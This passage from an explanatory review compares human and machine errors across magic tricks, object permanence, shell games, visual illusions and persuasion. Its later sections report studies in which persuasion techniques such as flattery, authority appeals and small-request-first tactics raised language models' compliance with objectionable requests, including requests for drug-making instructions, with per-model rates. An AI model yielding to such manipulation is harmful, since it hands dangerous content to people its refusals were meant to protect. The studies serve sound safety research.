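| 3. Dragging | Coins appear and disappear too fast to follow | Yes | No |
| 4. Placing | A fourth coin arrives in plain view while attention is elsewhere | Yes | No |
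| 5. Grasping | People assume that each hand takes one coin | Yes | No |
| 6. Trick 1, done badly on purpose | The coin visibly flies from hand to hand | No | Yes |
| 7. Trick 5, done slowly on purpose | People can see which coins each hand takes | No | No |

Zaghi-Lara and colleagues concluded from tricks 1 and 2 that some tricks can transfer from people to machines. A simpler description is that the network reproduced the labels it was trained on. If the person who made those labels had known the secret and clicked on the hand that really held the coin, the network would probably have learned to mark that hand.

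Tricks 3 to 5 didn't fool the network because it analyses every part of every frame, so speed can't overload it and misdirection doesn't work on it. Its labels also contained no assumption that two hands will share the coins evenly. It would mark the same places if the video ran backwards, though reversing the video would ruin most tricks for a human audience.

Trick 6 fooled only the network. The coin flew edge-on and looked like a rod, but the network had learned to detect a disc, so it kept marking the left fist, a fallback answer that came from a human guess. Human expectations about coins played no other part in the error.

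The experiment has serious limits. The network was trained on frames from the same videos it then marked, so it might not make the same errors on a new performance. Zaghi-Lara and colleagues decided themselves what counted as being fooled, and they reported no audience counts for the tricks. When a hand's posture didn't match the training frames, the network sometimes marked the magician's eyes or jacket buttons instead.

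### A video model that loses hidden objects

The tracking network could only repeat guesses that a person had given it. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, learned from video without human labels. It has an encoder, which turns video into internal features, and a predictor, which fills in the features of hidden parts. The gap between the predicted features and the actual ones is the prediction error, which researchers often use as a measure of surprise.

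In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2 on clips from three collections of magic tricks, including MagicCATs, and measured the models' surprise in six ways. None of the measures tracked the moments people rated as surprising any better than the amount of motion on screen did.

This could mean that the model had no expectation for the trick to violate, or that the measures missed it. In one collection, only 3 of the 99 rated moments came within a second of a closed hand visibly reopening. Xie and Alanwar therefore built a more direct test:

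1. Draw a video of a ball moving across a textured background.
2. Make two versions of what follows. In one the ball keeps moving, and in the other it vanishes. Everything outside the ball's path is identical.
3. Hide the path from that moment on, and let the predictor fill it in.
4. Check whether the prediction is closer to the encoder's features for the version with the ball or the version without it.

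The middle-sized model's prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes at the first step, but in none of them 0.27 seconds later. The other two sizes also stopped predicting the ball after one step. The 92% is partly bias, because the model's first-step prediction was closer to the version with the ball 30% of the time even when there had never been a ball.

The three models kept the ball more often when it had stopped before it was out of sight. From about half a second on, they kept it in 13% to 41% of scenes on average. A program that copied the last visible view would have kept it in 97% to 98%.

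The encoder's features still contained the information. A simple classifier reading them always detected whether the ball was there, and it identified whether a closed box contained a ball with 91% to 100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. When the encoder's classifier was applied to the predictor's output, it found the ball in the box in only 2% of scenes after half a second. The predictions retained a trace of hidden objects, but it was usually too weak to change the result of the comparison.

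The encoder also lost track of the object when the hands were real. Xie and Alanwar added a digital coin to videos of open palms. A classifier detected the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but with only 56% to 59% accuracy once the hand had closed.

### Why a vanish needs an expectation

A coin can only seem to vanish to a spectator who expects it to be there. Surprise can be measured as −ln p, where p is the probability the spectator gave to the outcome. For a spectator who thinks there is a 95% chance that a closed hand holds a coin, the surprise is 3.0 if the hand opens empty and 0.05 if the coin is there.

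For a spectator who gives the coin only a 5% chance of still being in the hand, these numbers are reversed. This spectator expects an empty hand and would be surprised to see the coin. V-JEPA 2 doesn't output such probabilities, but its predictions for a hidden region soon resemble an empty region, so an empty hand would add little to its prediction error.

This may explain why the model's error didn't follow human surprise in the magic clips. The link is unproven, because few of the rated moments involved a reopening hand and the drawn scenes were much simpler than a magic trick. How long the ball stayed in the predictions also depended on the test. When the researchers also hid 90% of the surrounding picture, as V-JEPA 2's training does, the middle-sized model kept the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, but the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

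Training can supply the missing expectation. The middle-sized model's predictor at first expected a ball inside a moving box in at most 5% of scenes, and after 3,000 training steps on drawn scenes with boxes, it expected the ball in all of them. But when Xie and Alanwar trained only the predictor on real hands, it predicted a coin in any hand that had held one, even if the video had shown someone taking the coin away. Training the encoder as well, with examples of removed coins, corrected this error on a small set of new videos but only partly on the hands in MagicCATs.

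### An honest shell game

V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos-Predict1, a video model from Nvidia, both had trouble with objects inside moving containers, though Cosmos-Predict1 did remember a ball in a stationary box. In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of three identical cups and swaps the cups around. Street operators often cheat by secretly moving the ball. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) tested vision-language models on an honest version with five swaps and on a similar card game. All the existing models tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

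An older test had made the models look better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on that test's cup videos, but some of the cups were transparent or easy to tell apart. It scored 31% on the videos with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap. Most models could remember where the ball had started, since they scored almost perfectly when nobody moved the cups, but a single swap caused a large drop.

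Newer models can solve short cup games if they reason in writing first. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 30% on the five-swap game when it answered directly and 84% when it reasoned first. With reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96% with five swaps but only 34% with 16, while GPT-6 Sol scored 78% with 16.

Ye and colleagues then changed a small open model so that it uses its result from each moment of the video to process the next. After training on games with at most eight cup swaps, the changed model scored 91% on games with 16. The unchanged model, trained on the same data, scored 37%.

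A secret move can fool a model only if the model can already follow the ball in an honest game. If the operator secretly moves the ball to another cup, a spectator who follows the cups perfectly will always choose the wrong one, while a spectator who guesses will be right a third of the time. Neither study included a secret move, so nobody knows whether one would fool the models that can now follow the ball.

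### Visual illusions in vision-language models

Visual illusions are easier to try on machines than magic tricks, because an illusion needs only a picture and a question. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that early vision-language models mostly did not give the answers people give, although larger models came closer. Many of the models could not tell that two objects were identical even in a picture without an illusion.

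A human-like answer may also come from recognising a famous picture. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested models on ten well-known illusions that had been altered to remove the illusion. In one, two lines that normally only look unequal had very different lengths. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini described most of these pictures as illusions. Ullman concluded that the models were probably matching pictures to similar ones from their training, and that this also cast doubt on their human-like answers to real illusions.

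GPT-5 made the same kind of mistake. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) asked each question in two opposite forms and gave credit only when both answers were right. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on classic illusions, but only 4.5% after they changed the pictures so that the familiar answer was wrong. The same changes to pictures without the misleading surroundings lowered its score from 96.6% to 52.2%. GPT-5 therefore had some trouble seeing the changes, but the familiar illusion made its answers much worse. Sun and colleagues found different causes in other models, such as the Qwen models, which seemed limited mainly by how well they processed the pictures.

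The largest of these experiments was designed to separate a model's perception from its knowledge. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, made 300 new drawings based on 25 illusions. Some showed the illusion, some reversed the elements that cause it, and others left those elements out. Watanabe asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about each drawing in eight ways, with and without extended reasoning, and collected 460,800 answers.

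The wording of the question greatly changed the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the illusion when the question asked for the physical fact (such as which line is actually longer), and when it stated that fact and then asked how the drawing looked. The last column counts the illusions for which answers to the second question clearly depended on the elements that cause the illusion.

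| Model | Physical fact (%) | Appearance, after the truth (%) | Illusions with a clear effect, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, without reasoning | 13 | 71 | 6 |
| Haiku, with reasoning | 3 | 81 | 14 |
| Sonnet, without reasoning | 0.4 | 89 | 13 |
| Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.6 | 87 | 16 |

### Seeing an illusion or knowing about it

People also keep seeing an illusion after they learn the truth, so the models' answers about appearance seem very human. Several of Watanabe's results suggest that these answers depend on the drawing. When the elements that cause the illusion made the other line look longer, the models often switched their answers. They still gave the answer that matched the illusion when the question falsely stated that the other line was longer, although Sonnet usually accepted such statements about drawings without an illusion.

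But some answers clearly came from recognition. For five figures, at least one of the models gave the illusion answer even when the elements that cause the illusion were missing or altered. One was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe turned the notches outward so that people no longer see a triangle, but the models still reported one at least 90% of the time.

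The reversed drawings can't rule out knowledge as the explanation for the other figures either. Textbooks show the Müller-Lyer illusion and also explain which kind of arrowhead makes a line look longer. A model that had learned this rule could apply it to a new drawing, reversed or not, without perceiving the lines as unequal.

The physical-fact question has a similar weakness. Someone who had never seen the Müller-Lyer illusion and had no ruler would probably name the same line whether we asked which was longer or which looked longer. The models answered the two questions differently, but they could have done so either by measuring the lines accurately or by repeating the standard answer that the lines in this figure are equal. Watanabe also tested the models on lines that differed in length by 10%, and they mostly got these right, but those drawings had no arrowheads. Using unequal lines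 in the illusions, as Sun and colleagues did, would show whether the models were measuring the lines or repeating the standard answer.

Watanabe concludes that the data can't show whether a model perceives such figures as people do or has only learned descriptions of how they look. An illusion that nobody had described in writing would be a better test, provided the researchers first checked that it worked on people.

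### Persuasion techniques tried on language models

Language models learn from text written by people, so they have had much more opportunity to pick up human social habits than human ways of seeing. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with seven established principles of persuasion, including appeals to authority, flattery and getting someone to agree to something small first. Across 28,000 conversations, these techniques raised the share of objectionable requests the model fulfilled from 33% to 72%.

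In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), the same team tested three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. They compared each persuasive request with a similar one that lacked the persuasive element. Across 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Each of the seven principles increased compliance on all three models, and 19 of these 21 increases were statistically significant.

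The size of the effect varied a lot. Getting the model to agree to an easier, related request beforehand raised compliance from 47% to 83%, while flattery raised it only from 19% to 26%. Meincke and colleagues warn against using these differences to rank the principles, because the results depended on the exact wording.

Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where several of the researchers work, reported that newer models seem harder to persuade. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different requests, which may help explain the result. Some conversations in the earlier study only asked the model to insult the user, which is much less serious than the later study's request for drug-making instructions. The newer models sometimes recognised flattery in their written reasoning, and people are also less susceptible to a tactic when they are aware of it.

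Other techniques work on some models and backfire on others. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for something smaller. In the original experiment with people, this raised agreement from 16.7% to 50%, though later research found a much smaller average effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested the technique on nine models, using requests for negative opinions about types of institution. The table shows how often six of them fulfilled the smaller request.

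| Model | Asked directly (%) | After refusing the larger request (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 2 |

The change for GPT-5 mini could be chance, but the other five changes are too large to be chance. All seven principles in the 2026 study made Haiku 4.5 more compliant, but this technique made it less compliant. The benefit for Opus 5 was also narrow, since the technique lowered its compliance by 13 percentage points when Jordan used requests that the model had refused in standard safety tests.

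### Inherited errors and shared mechanisms

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn to yield to persuasion from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and return favours. Training on human feedback may then strengthen this tendency, because raters prefer polite and cooperative answers. The model would inherit the error by reproducing what people do, without needing a feeling of obligation or whatever else makes people do it.

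Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, since the door-in-the-face technique had opposite effects on models that presumably learned from much of the same writing. Jordan interprets the results as models staying consistent with their own earlier refusals. A model that applies its refusal only to the larger request can grant the smaller one, but a model that applies it to the whole topic will refuse again. How a developer trains a model to refuse could therefore matter as much as the human habits in its training data.

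Researchers can test whether a machine inherited an error from people or shares the mechanism that causes the error in people. An inherited error should depend on what people wrote or clicked, so different training data should remove it. If the machine shares the human mechanism, it should also fall for new tricks that nobody has explained to it, and it should stop making the error under the same conditions as people do.

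The coin-tracking network fails this test of whether people and machines share a mechanism. It made the human error where a person had supplied that error, but it was not fooled by tricks that depend on human attention and grouping. It also marked the wrong hand even when a clumsy throw revealed the secret to people. Results for vision-language models are mixed. Their answers often change when the drawing changes, but sometimes stay the same after the cause of the illusion is removed.

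Networks that have never read about illusions are better evidence for a shared mechanism. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained only on images responded to some illusions much as people do. Ullman argues more generally that if a system could have learned to process images in many ways and still falls for human illusions, it may have learned a way similar to ours. That argument is much weaker for a model that has also read explanations of the illusions.

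A persuasion technique can manipulate a language model without creating a sense of obligation in it, if the model has learned from human text to answer as though it had one. But such inherited errors are harder to predict from psychology, because they depend on what each developer's training kept, strengthened or removed. The most direct test of whether errors are inherited would be to train two otherwise identical models, one without any text that describes illusions or shows people giving in to persuasion. Any human-like errors that both models made would need another explanation.
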